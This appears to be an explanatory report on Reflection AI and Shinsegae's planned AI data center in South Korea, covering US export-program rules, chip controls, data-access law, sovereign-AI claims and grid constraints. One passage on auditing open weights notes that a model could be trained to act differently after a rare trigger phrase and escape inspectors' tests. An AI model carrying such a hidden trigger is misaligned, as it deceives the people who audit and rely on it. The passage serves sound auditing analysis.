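President Trump ordered the creation of the program on July 23, 2025. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sets out a policy of keeping the United States ahead in AI and reducing other countries' reliance on AI from US adversaries. In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that make a joint offer.

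Each consortium has to offer a full-stack package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) divides the package into five layers, which the table compares with Reflection and Shinsegae's plan.

| Layer | What it includes | In the Korean project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | Nvidia GPUs, which Reflection is to provide |
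| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labeling | Possibly part of Reflection's "full-stack engineering" |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Reflection's open-weight models |
| 4. Security | Protection of the models and systems | Possibly part of Reflection's "full-stack engineering" |
| 5. Applications | Software for a sector or task, such as finance or coding | AI systems that Reflection adapts to each client |

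The project resembles a full-stack package, but Reflection and Shinsegae might not qualify as a consortium by themselves. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value has to be a member. For hardware, that would probably be Nvidia or a company that sells its servers, and Nvidia did not sign the MOU.

The lead company, or "anchor member", must be American and have experience selling abroad. Shinsegae could therefore take part but not lead. Reflection is American, but in the spring of 2026 it had not released a large model, so it might have struggled to show that it could supply several countries.

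The rules on national origin vary by layer:

- **Hardware.** Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but most have come from factories in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. A package based on them could fall short, though that would not automatically rule it out.
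- **Models.** Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from another country can also qualify if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it.
- **Chinese suppliers.** Consortium members, subcontractors and local partners cannot come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or have majority owners there. Commerce also refuses any package that contains an open-weight model from such a company, even if an American company runs it.

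In exceptional cases, a foreign company (a "National Champion Enterprise" in the call) can be the main supplier of hardware or models in a package for its own country. The program therefore doesn't require every ally to use an American model, and a Korean developer such as LG could in principle supply the models in a package for South Korea.

Commerce first checks that an application is complete, which it aims to do within 14 business days. It then consults the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and aims to decide within another 60 days whether to grant approval, which it calls "designation". Officials judge whether the package serves the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula or a limit on the number they can approve.

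### What support is on offer

American officials may introduce designated consortia to foreign governments, present them at events and argue for them when a buyer is choosing a supplier. The Commerce Department can review their export license applications sooner, and they can also get help with financing.

Financing would matter most to Reflection and Shinsegae, since the site could cost 12 to 15 trillion won including chips and they have named no outside lender. The executive order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The laws it cites for this support govern the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, and the Trade and Development Agency. The Export-Import Bank is the most likely source of money for a Korean project because it helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, while the other two agencies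 were created mainly to support projects in poorer countries.

A loan for the GPUs would cover the most expensive part of the project. But designation only moves a financing request forward, and each agency still applies its own lending standards.

Under the call for proposals, designation does not guarantee a license, a loan, any particular diplomatic help or a sale. The Commerce Department can also support a competing consortium for the same customer.

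### Where the program stands

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported on the day of the Shinsegae signing that the program's rollout had been delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". That day, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that two types of consortium could apply. A "pre-set" consortium offers a complete package to many buyers, while an "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and supplies only the layers it needs. In April, the government published the detailed call, which covered only pre-set consortia and left the rules for on-demand ones until later.

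Commerce still received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Fogel said this was three times as many as expected. IANS reported that officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff for this kind of work.

On November 16, Commerce designated the first 33 consortia, about two months after its own timetable called for decisions on even the last applications. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counts 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several lead more than one consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce leads another. American trade officials abroad will show the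 packages to governments and companies as a "menu". A Korean bank that might rent computing from Shinsegae could therefore hear about Microsoft's package from the same US government that praised Shinsegae's project.

The program also has a new name, the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", though the packages contain ordinary commercial products such as cloud services and security software. The office where Reflection and Shinsegae signed their MOU is now the National SI Center.

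### Did Commerce select the project?

Korean and international coverage made the project sound like an official part of the program. A Break News headline called it the US government's "No. 1" AI export. Particle.news wrote in *Reflection AI and Shinsegae Sign MOU* that the agreement "is presented as the first project" under the program.

Commerce could not have formally selected the deal when Reflection and Shinsegae signed it on March 16, because it only began accepting applications on April 1 and designated the first consortia in November. Those designations covered standing packages rather than individual deals. Reflection could belong to one of the 33 consortia without leading it, but that would not mean Commerce had approved the data center in South Korea.

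The on-demand route, which opened on November 30, suits the project much better because it is meant for specific deals. The partners would have to supply only the layers that the data center needs. If Commerce follows the timetable it uses for pre-set consortia, it would decide on an application filed on the first day around mid-February 2027.

Shinsegae's phrase makes sense as a description of the ceremony. The partners signed in the government's new export office on its opening day, with the commerce secretary between them, as his department was announcing the program's next phase. The project was an early showcase, and the public endorsement could help the partners get meetings with lenders and Korean officials, but it did not give them the benefits of designation.

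### Pax Silica and the Foundry School

The State Department has its own reason to support the project. It runs Pax Silica, an economic security partnership that aims to strengthen supply chains for AI and other strategic technologies. South Korea signed the partnership's founding declaration in December 2025. It is an important member because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are two of the main makers of memory chips, which AI computers need in large quantities.

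In August 2026 the department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). As part of Pax Silica, the US government also worked with Stanford University to develop the Foundry School, a training program for entrepreneurs, engineers and manufacturing leaders. Chung Yong-jin, Shinsegae's chairman, attended the school's launch in Washington on September 3 at the invitation of Vice President JD Vance and the State Department. Other guests included Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the heads of the chip companies Micron and Applied Materials.

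Helberg praised the partnership again at the event. Lee (2026) reports in *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* that he called it an important milestone in cooperation between the two countries and described Chung as a strong partner in building trusted AI supply chains. Laskin thanked Chung during a panel discussion. Shinsegae said at the time that the partners were still setting up the joint venture and choosing a site, so Helberg was praising the partnership more than any progress on the data center.

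That relationship could still be useful. Under the executive order, the secretary of state chairs the group of agencies that coordinates financing for designated packages. If Reflection and Shinsegae get a designation and ask for a loan, they will already know senior people in the State Department.

### Why American chips and models might keep out Chinese ones

The strategic argument is that a country's first large purchases shape its later ones. A company that fills a data center with Nvidia chips also hires engineers who know Nvidia's programming tools and writes software that depends on them. It would have to rewrite and retest much of that software to switch to chips from a Chinese company such as Huawei, so buying from Nvidia again is easier when the first chips wear out or become outdated.

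Models can have a similar effect. Once an insurer has trained a model on its claims records, connected it to its databases and taught its staff to use it, the insurer has reasons to keep it. Each sale also gives the American developer money for its next model and denies a Chinese competitor a customer. Laskin made this argument when he called open models a Trojan horse for chips and software.

Reema Bhattacharya, who heads Asia research at the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, told AFP that such deals help Washington strengthen its partners and reduce their reliance on China. But she said most Asian governments don't want to choose between the two countries. She expects them to work with the United States on their own terms while making concessions to China to keep relations stable. An American data center in South Korea would not stop the South Korean government or Korean companies from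 doing business with China.

### Was it really a win?

The export was still only a possibility when the administration welcomed the deal in March, since an MOU is not an order for chips. Supporters can fairly reply that a government has to back a large project early for its help to matter, since it can do little once the buyer has signed a final contract. If the center is built at full size, the chips alone could bring in several billion dollars.

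The administration may also have been supporting a deal that would have happened anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) makes this criticism of the program in general, arguing that the government should use it as a tool of foreign policy, not as "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". The criticism could also apply to the Shinsegae deal, because Laskin first approached Chung in December 2025, months before the program accepted applications. The government may still have helped bring them together, since Chung was in the United States at the time for Vance's dinner.

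South Korea was also already buying American chips. Samsung, SK and Hyundai planned to install Nvidia GPUs before Shinsegae signed anything, and NVIDIA (2026) announced Naver's larger order of its systems in July. If Shinsegae had not entered the business, its future customers could have rented Nvidia chips from one of these companies.

The call for proposals says the case for support is strongest where American help can sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Shinsegae doesn't seem to be such a buyer. The only company known to have lost a partnership with Shinsegae because of Reflection is OpenAI, which is also American.

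A stronger argument for calling the deal a win is that it would add American models to the American chips. Naver buys Nvidia's hardware but also develops its own AI models, so its data centers do less to spread American ones. Reflection's models would be central to the Shinsegae project, so it is closer to the full-stack export that the executive order describes.

But models are also the easiest part to replace. Anyone can download the leading Chinese open-weight models, which run on Nvidia chips, and several of them score higher than Reflection's Beam. A company that rents GPUs from Shinsegae could install Alibaba's Qwen the same day. Because many applications send requests to models in a standard format, switching may take little more than some testing and a few software changes. The deal would therefore tie customers less firmly to the models it would add than to the chips, which Korean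 companies were buying anyway.

Reflection's advantage is that some customers will not consider a Chinese model. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or aren't allowed to. Korean ministries and defense suppliers may have similar concerns, but Reflection would still have to compete with Korean models for their business.

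American policy could increase the number of such customers. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), reads the call for proposals as "clearly designed" to steer American companies and their partners away from Chinese AI. It says Washington might also try to persuade allies to adopt similar restrictions. If South Korea adopted them, companies there would have fewer open models to choose from, and Reflection's would become more attractive. Without such rules, a customer could still download Chinese models later, because the export program only controls what goes into a designated package.

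### Which US chip rules would apply to the site?

American export law covers Nvidia's most powerful chips even when the buyer is in an allied country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which sales need a license. Its October 2023 rules required a license to sell advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever the sale took place. They did not require one for an ordinary sale to a Korean company in South Korea. Faster license reviews, one of the main benefits of designation, would therefore have been worth less to Shinsegae than to a buyer in a country where every large order needed a license.

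A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia chips can often rent them in another country and use them over the internet. In November 2026, Commerce tightened the rules for data centers that rent out their computers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new rule restricts chip sales to such data centers in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips have also needed a license since November 19 if they are for a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

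South Korea is not under a US arms embargo, so unless it is one of the five other countries, the rule's effect on the Shinsegae site would depend on who rents the computers. The partners plan to serve Korean companies and public agencies, which should not cause a problem. They would still have to check who their customers are, including who owns them and whether they resell computing. A large contract with a Chinese company's Korean branch could require the joint venture to get a license for its next delivery of chips.

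Through E-mart, Shinsegae shares the online marketplace Gmarket with Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. This does not make Shinsegae a Chinese company under the program's ownership test, which is based on majority ownership. But if Gmarket wanted to rent a large amount of computing at the new site, Reflection and Shinsegae's joint venture would have to determine whether Gmarket counted as a Chinese customer.

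The rule could change before it affects the project. Commerce issued it as an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect while the department could still revise it in response to comments. Reflection and Shinsegae have not chosen a site, so they may not need their first chips for several years.

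## Would the data center give South Korea control over its AI?

The data center would give South Korean customers a lot of control over some parts of their AI and very little over others. They could test and adapt a downloaded Reflection model in South Korea, and keep using it even if the company withdrew. But they would still need Nvidia's chips and, if they stayed with Reflection, its later models. The US government could restrict both. Whether US authorities could demand customers' data depends partly on who would own and run the computers, which the partners have not settled.

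### What "sovereign" can mean

People use "sovereign AI" for very different degrees of control. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an article promoting Naver's AI model on a European Commission website, defines it strictly, as infrastructure and models that a country or company can "fully own and control". AFP's story in The Star defines it more loosely, as countries' aim to depend less on foreign platforms and make sure that AI systems follow local rules, such as those on privacy. An American model running in South Korea could meet the looser definition but not the strict one.

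Reflection and Shinsegae's claims are closer to the strict definition. In their joint release, they promised "fully sovereign frontier capabilities built and operated on home soil" and "technological self-sufficiency". They were more careful about the model, writing that South Korea would keep "broad visibility" into the technology, which is less than owning it.

Hardly any country could pass the strict test, since even the United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. Risk analyst Reema Bhattacharya, commenting on the deal, told AFP that few Asian countries could realistically expect to become fully self-sufficient in AI soon. She sees governments trying to reduce their vulnerability instead. Checking each kind of control separately is therefore more useful.

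| Question | Reflection and Shinsegae's plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Where would the data be? | In South Korea | Promised |
| Who would own the building? | Shinsegae is to secure it, but the joint venture might own it | Undecided |
| Who would own the chips? | Reflection is to provide them, but the partners have not named an owner | Undecided |
| Who would run the system? | Reflection in one account, both partners in others | Undecided |
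| Who could inspect and change the model? | Anyone with a copy of the weights, but without the training data | Known for Beam, undecided for later models |
| Whose law would apply? | Korean law, and possibly US law as well | US reach depends on who controls the data |
| Who could cut off supply? | Washington could restrict new chips and models, but not switch off downloaded weights | Known |

### Data, ownership and operation

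Storing data in South Korea makes it easier for Korean regulators and courts to enforce the country's privacy law, but it doesn't guarantee that the data stays there. Cloud operators often send error reports, usage records and backup copies to other sites, and an engineer in California can log in to a computer in Korea. The partners have not published rules for such transfers or remote access.

The data center could end up partly foreign-owned. If Reflection held most of the joint venture's shares, the venture would be a Korean company under American control. If the partners financed the chips the way Naver did, an outside investor would own the chips and could repossess them if the venture stopped paying.

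The operator would have more day-to-day influence. Its engineers hold administrator accounts that let them install software, copy files and shut machines down. Oladimeji reports that Reflection would operate the equipment, while The Asia Business Daily and DigitalToday describe joint operation. The partners could give the accounts only to Korean staff and admit Reflection's engineers for supervised repairs. That would cost little compared with the chips and would give customers much more control.

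### Could US authorities demand the data?

The main legal worry about an American operator is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. Under the act, US authorities can require a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The act settled a dispute that began in 2013, when US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016.

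Under the act, US investigators still need a legal order to obtain data from foreign servers. For the contents of messages and files, they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with another country's law. US agreements with Britain and Australia give providers a specific right to make this objection. Without such an agreement, the court weighs the two countries' interests case by case, and the result is less certain for the provider.

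Whether a US court could obtain data from Shinsegae's customers would depend mainly on whether Reflection had "control" of it. If Reflection's staff could open a customer's files, a court could probably order Reflection to produce them, even if Shinsegae owned the building. If Korean staff ran the site and Reflection only supplied software, prosecutors would have a much weaker case, though they might argue that Reflection's share in the joint venture gave it control. If a ministry ran Beam on its own servers, Reflection would have nothing to hand over.

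Encryption would help if the customer alone held the keys, because the operator then couldn't hand over readable data. But a model normally has to work on unencrypted text. Nvidia's recent chips can shield data from the operator during processing, a technique called confidential computing. The partners haven't said whether they would use it.

Korean law would apply to the site in every case. An American operator could receive a US order to disclose personal data that Korean privacy law forbids it to send abroad. It would then have to break one of the two laws or get a court to resolve the conflict.

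### What happens if an American supplier withdraws?

The best argument for open weights is that the US government can cut off Korean access to closed models, as it did three months after Reflection and Shinsegae signed the MOU. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to 이 (2026), in *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급*. The ban on Fable 5 was temporary, as Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Korean customers could not restore their access while it lasted, because Anthropic does not release its models' weights.

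A customer who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't have this problem, because the model runs without any contact with the developer. Beam's license also lets users keep and change their copies. If the U.S. government barred Reflection from serving foreigners, a Korean bank's copy of Beam would keep working unchanged.

The protection weakens as the model ages. Kan and colleagues warn that a developer may stop publishing its models, which could leave a customer with strict security needs stuck in 2028 with a model from 2027. They add that licenses for open models are becoming more restrictive. Beam's license is permissive, but it covers only Beam and does not oblige Reflection to publish its next model. Customers could switch fairly easily to another developer's open model.

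Chips are harder to replace. The GPUs already in the building would keep running after a US export ban, but they would gradually fail or become outdated, and the operator would have trouble getting new ones, spare parts and Nvidia's software updates. *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government* (Gordon, 2026) profiles Rebellions, one of South Korea's chip designers, which competes with Nvidia on running AI models cheaply but not on training them. Its chips could eventually do some of the work that the data center's customers need most. Companies that wanted to train large models would still need GPUs or something similar, and Reflection and Shinsegae have announced only Nvidia chips.

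A cutoff would therefore cause a slow decline at the Korean site, whereas users of a closed American model would lose service immediately. The site's customers would have months or years to find alternatives. This is a considerable benefit, but they could get it by running open weights in any Korean data center.

### What can inspectors learn from open weights?

Korean engineers who have a model's weights can test it on confidential material without the developer watching. They can run the same version for years, so unrequested updates don't change its behavior. They can also record the model's internal calculations as it answers and train it further on Korean documents.

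Inspectors can't read the weights the way a programmer reads source code. Beam has 501 billion of them, and no single one has a meaning they could look up. Testing can show how the model answers the questions inspectors try, but not how it would answer every other question. If somebody had trained it to behave differently after a rare phrase, inspectors could miss this because they might never type the phrase.

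Reflection also planned from the start to keep its training data private. Suppose a ministry found that Beam gave a slanted account of Dokdo, the islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. The ministry could correct the answers with more training, but it couldn't check which texts had caused the slant or whether they had affected other answers. It also couldn't tell whether the data included Korean citizens' personal information. Without the data and the full training process, nobody in South Korea could rebuild the model from scratch. Laskin's promise that South Korea could "audit and evolve" the technology is therefore only partly true.

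### South Korea's own models

The South Korean government is paying for models that would not have this gap. In June 2025, it announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. According to Kan and colleagues, the project is meant to give Korean organizations a model they can run and change themselves, without involving a foreign AI company.

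The government runs the project as a tournament. Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 it chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the AI business of the game company NC, and the startup Upstage. It rented computing power equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all five could use. Officials would review the teams about every six months, each time dropping the weakest and moving its resources to the others.

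In the first round, benchmark scores counted for 40 percent, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. NC AI came last. The government also disqualified Naver, which had used parts of Alibaba's Qwen models to convert images and sound into numbers that its main model could process. Naver said it had developed its own versions and could swap them in at any time, but officials refused to readmit it. They held an extra competition to fill the place and chose Motif Technologies, a startup founded in February 2025.

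Naver's disqualification shows how strictly the government defines an independent model. Teams could copy a foreign design, but they had to train every component themselves, starting from new weights. The government's program would reject a version of Beam adapted by a Korean company, which Reflection and Shinsegae call "sovereign," because its weights would come from Reflection.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif all published new models in July 2026, and the government announced the results of the second round on August 18. Under the original plan, this round would leave three teams, and the government would pick two winners at the end of the year. Kan and colleagues wrote in September that the tournament had eliminated the best open model made outside China. If they are right, a Korean team had already built a better open model than any American company when Reflection released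 Beam in October, and the government's selection process can eliminate a very good model.

The teams have achieved this with little money. The total government budget is about $350 million, compared with the $2 billion Reflection raised in October 2025 alone, though the Korean companies also spend their own money. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수*, reports that the science ministry's July plan calls for a domestic model at about the level of the world's top ten, and for a free chatbot for the whole population by the end of 2026. One index ranked Beam tenth among open-weight models alone, so if the ministry also counts closed models, it is aiming higher than Beam.

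South Korea's own models still run mostly on American chips. The government is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs, which it is placing with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Nvidia announced in 2025 that public and private projects together would use more than 250,000 of its GPUs. Using a Korean model would therefore end South Korea's dependence on a foreign developer but not on Nvidia.

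### Serving public agencies

Naver, NHN and Kakao would compete with Shinsegae for the same customers, and they already have government GPUs in their data centers and years of cloud experience. Naver can also offer its own HyperCLOVA X model, even though it is out of the tournament. Naver, too, lacks full control over its hardware, because of its financing contract with Brookfield. But it is a Korean operator that trains its own model, a combination Reflection and Shinsegae can't match.

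The joint venture would also need a security certificate from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), to sell to ministries and other public bodies. Inspectors check, among other things, that the provider keeps the data in South Korea, limits who can access it and can recover from a failure. A center that rented out computing power and sold finished software would need a separate certificate for each.

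Since 2023 the program has had three levels:

- **Low** covers systems with public data and no personal information. A provider may separate public agencies from its other customers by software alone.
- **Moderate** covers systems with internal government data. The provider has to give public agencies physically separate equipment.
- **High** covers the most sensitive systems, such as those for national security, diplomacy and criminal investigations. It also requires physical separation.

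Microsoft, Google and Amazon obtained certificates at the low level between December 2024 and April 2025. The physical separation rule has kept large American providers out of more sensitive work because they usually serve all their customers from shared equipment. US trade officials have complained about the rule for years. A new building could have separate halls for public agencies from the start. That would give Shinsegae an advantage over the American companies, but not over Naver or NHN, which already hold certificates.

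The joint venture can't get a certificate until it has a service for inspectors to examine. The National Intelligence Service also reviews the security of government systems, and its judgment could depend heavily on who holds the administrator accounts. Officials have been revising these rules, so the requirements may change before the center opens.

### Does the South Korean government support the plan?

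Reflection and Shinsegae wrote in March that the US and South Korean governments supported their agreement. The US commerce secretary confirmed US support in person. Published accounts contain no similar statement from South Korea's ministries or president's office.

The government has done much more for other projects. The first stage of its data center program leaves Shinsegae out. *정부, AIDC 메가프로젝트 전방위 지원* (강, 2026) reports that the science ministry formed a task force of several ministries in July to support that program. President Lee also visited the SK and GS sites in November. This does not mean that the government opposes Shinsegae's plan. Officials may have encouraged it privately, and they have little to approve because the project has no site or joint venture.

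Government policy is compatible with using a foreign model in a Korean data center, but not with replacing domestic models. South Korea's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 lists computing infrastructure and AI models as separate goals. 심 (2026) reports in *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"* that Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, has said a country without its own AI will end up depending on others. In November, 강 (2026) reported in *AI 3강 도약, 기술 경쟁력·국민 체감 함께 높인다* that the government was still working on data centers, chips and domestic models together.

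The Asia Business Daily, which supports the project, wrote that Reflection's approach matches the government's sovereign AI policy, and that South Korea needs reliable open-weight models to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Financial News also welcomed the project in an editorial, but its argument was about growth and competition rather than control of the technology. It urged the government to ease its rules on power, sites and the environment for large data centers.

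Korean critics of dependence on foreign AI have mostly written about the country as a whole. In July the columnist Choi Eun-soo (2026), in *폭탄이 된 '빌려 쓰는 AI'*, argued that the important question about a model is now who has the authority to cut off access to it, rather than how powerful it is. Open weights resolve this concern only for models that customers have already downloaded. Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst goes further in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, which argues that governments and companies use the language of autonomy while remaining dependent on infrastructure that the United States dominates. The Shinsegae plan fits her description well, since an American official promoted it as a way to ensure that allies build with the United States.

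An Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University in Seoul, argues in *소버린AI는?...'모델'보다 '공급망'을 봐야* (2026) that people should judge sovereign AI by the supply chain more than by the model. His argument also applies to South Korea's own program. By that standard, a second source of chips would help South Korea more than replacing Beam with a model from LG.

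## What must happen before it can be built, and how far has it got?

By early December 2026, Reflection and Shinsegae had not announced completing any of the steps between their March memorandum and a working data center. In September they were still setting up the joint venture and choosing a site, and later reports describe the data center as a plan. The grid connection will probably be the hardest step, especially if Shinsegae wants to build near Seoul. Judging by how long other Korean projects have taken, a first stage could open between mid-2029 and late 2031.

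| Step | Latest public status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Form the joint venture | In preparation, due by the end of 2026 | 구, September 14 |
| Choose a site | In progress, no location named | 구, September 14 |
| Secure a grid connection | To be worked out after the joint venture exists | BizHanKook, March |
| Obtain permits | Talks with agencies and local governments to follow the joint venture | DigitalToday, March |
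| Raise the money | To be worked out after the joint venture exists | BizHanKook, March |
| Order the chips | Nvidia is to supply GPUs to Reflection, no order announced | DigitalToday, March |
| Sign customers | None named | – |
| Build in stages | Not started | – |

### The joint venture

The joint venture comes first because it would be the company that signs the contracts for land, loans and electricity.

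According to Lee, Shinsegae said in early September that the partners were working on it, and 구's September 14 article reports the same status. On November 19, No was still describing what the facility "will offer". 이데일리 reported on December 4 that the group was pursuing the data center alongside its investments in foreign technology companies. Neither a candidate site nor a bid from a local government appears to be public.

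The partners could still meet their deadline, since registering a company in South Korea usually takes a few weeks at most. To meet the deadline, the company would need very little capital and no land. Agreeing on the terms takes longer, especially on what happens if one partner wants to leave.

Reuters reported on October 10 that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. Those talks make that question harder. Shinsegae would want to know who will own its partner, or at least have the right to leave if Reflection is sold. Shinsegae therefore has a good reason to wait, though neither company has said the talks are delaying the joint venture.

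### How much electricity would the site use?

Running at full load all year, the site would use 2.19 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 0.4 percent of the electricity sold in South Korea.

Most of that electricity would come through Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility that runs the grid and sells nearly all of the country's power. In October 2024 KEPCO raised its average price for large industrial users to about 183 won per kilowatt-hour. At a round 180 won, the yearly bill would be 394 billion won (about $290 million), more than E-mart's operating profit in 2025.

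The actual bill depends on how busy the computers are and on what the 250 megawatts covers. The table uses the same 1.25 overhead factor for cooling and electrical losses as the earlier cost estimates.

| Assumption | Yearly use | Cost at 180 won per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW for the whole site, full load | 2.19 TWh | 394 billion won |
| 250 MW for the whole site, average load of 70% | 1.53 TWh | 276 billion won |
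| 250 MW for the computers alone, full load | 2.74 TWh | 493 billion won |
| First stage of 40 MW, full load | 0.35 TWh | 63 billion won |

The electricity price could also change before the center opens. Each increase of 10 won per kilowatt-hour would add about 22 billion won a year to the center's bill at full load. KEPCO may also bill a data center at its commercial rates, which differ from its industrial rates.

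Electricity is still a small cost compared with the chips. The full electricity bill comes to about 440 won per GPU per hour across 103,000 GPUs, while the chips, building and interest would cost about 3,300 won. An owner would therefore pay a somewhat higher tariff to connect two years earlier, because GPUs lose value even without power.

Besides lowering the electricity bill, more efficient cooling would let the data center run more computers on the same grid connection. At a factor of 1.25, 200 of the 250 megawatts reach the computers. Lowering the factor to 1.15 would raise that to about 217 megawatts, and the owner could rent out the extra machines without asking KEPCO for more power.

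### The grid impact assessment

Any new user that wants 10 megawatts or more of electricity must pass a grid impact assessment. The requirement comes from a special law on distributed energy (power used near where it is generated) that took effect in June 2024. At 250 megawatts, Shinsegae's project is 25 times the threshold. Building it in stages would not avoid the review, because even a 40-megawatt first stage would be four times the threshold.

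The review is required because a very large user can cause problems far from its site. Grid operators keep spare capacity on their lines so that if one fails, the others can carry its share. A new 250-megawatt load uses up some of that capacity. It can also disturb the grid by switching off suddenly, because power plants then briefly produce more electricity than the remaining users are consuming.

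An applicant has to show that nearby lines and substations can carry the load and that the grid would stay stable. Officials also consider non-technical factors, such as how much of its own electricity the region generates and how the project would affect the local economy. These factors favor most provinces over Seoul.

Figures from a lawmaker's office for August 2024 to June 2025 show how large the difference is. The consulting firm Samil PwC gives them in *한국 AI 데이터센터 산업의 현재와 투자방향* (2026), a report on the Korean AI data center industry.

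| Location | Data centers reviewed | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul region | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Rest of the country | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 42% |

More than half of the projects failed, and an application near Seoul was less than a third as likely to pass as one elsewhere. The number of projects is small, and officials may have become stricter or more lenient since, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

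The queue was also long. By the end of the period, the ministry in charge had received 195 applications and reviewed 33, or about three a month. At that pace it would have needed another four and a half years to review the remaining 162. Shinsegae probably wouldn't have to wait that long, because some applicants withdraw and a government that wants AI data centers has good reason to speed up the reviews. But a company that hasn't applied yet can't assume it will get an answer within a few months.

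After passing, a user of this size normally connects to KEPCO's 154-kilovolt transmission network through its own substation. Someone has to build that substation and the line to it, and transformers, cables and high-voltage circuit breakers are in short supply worldwide, according to Samil PwC. The partners should therefore order this equipment long before they order any chips.

### Why is the Seoul region short of power?

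The Seoul region has about half of South Korea's people but few of its large power plants. Most of the nuclear plants are on the southeast coast, the coal plants are along the west and east coasts, and much of the solar power comes from the southwest. Long transmission lines carry this electricity to the capital. KEPCO has struggled to build more lines because towns along the routes object, and plants on the east coast have had to limit output because the existing lines were full.

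Samil PwC compares regions by power self-sufficiency, the electricity a region generates divided by the electricity it uses. A region with a figure above 100 percent sends power elsewhere.

| Region | Power self-sufficiency | AI data center project there |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 10.4% | STT Seoul 1 |
| Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul | 62.5% | – |
| Ulsan | 94% | SK and AWS |
| South Jeolla | 198% | National AI Computing Center |
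| Gangwon | 213% | GS, in Donghae |
| South Chungcheong | 214% | – |
| North Gyeongsang | 216% | Samsung SDS, in Gumi |

GS cited the Donghae region's abundant electricity generation at the groundbreaking as one reason for choosing the site, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026). But a regional surplus does not guarantee a connection at a particular site, because the nearest substation may be full. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) notes that even GS began construction without saying where its power would come from.

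South Korea as a whole doesn't have enough grid capacity for all its planned data centers either. Samil PwC compares the power that developers have requested from KEPCO with what KEPCO can supply.

| Year | Requested | Available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,724 MW | 2,514 MW | 210 MW |
| 2025 (forecast) | 4,866 MW | 3,738 MW | 1,128 MW |
| 2026 (forecast) | 6,531 MW | 4,578 MW | 1,953 MW |
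| 2027 (forecast) | 7,343 MW | 4,718 MW | 2,625 MW |

Real demand may be lower than the requests, because a developer can apply for power before it has customers or money. But these forecasts predate the government's June 2026 plan, under which SK, GS and Naver will be looking for grid capacity at the same time as Shinsegae.

### Where could Shinsegae build?

Shinsegae will probably have to buy or lease land for the data center outside the Seoul area. Several of its biggest developments, including the Hwaseong theme park and the bus terminal site, are in or near Seoul, where the grid has the least spare capacity.

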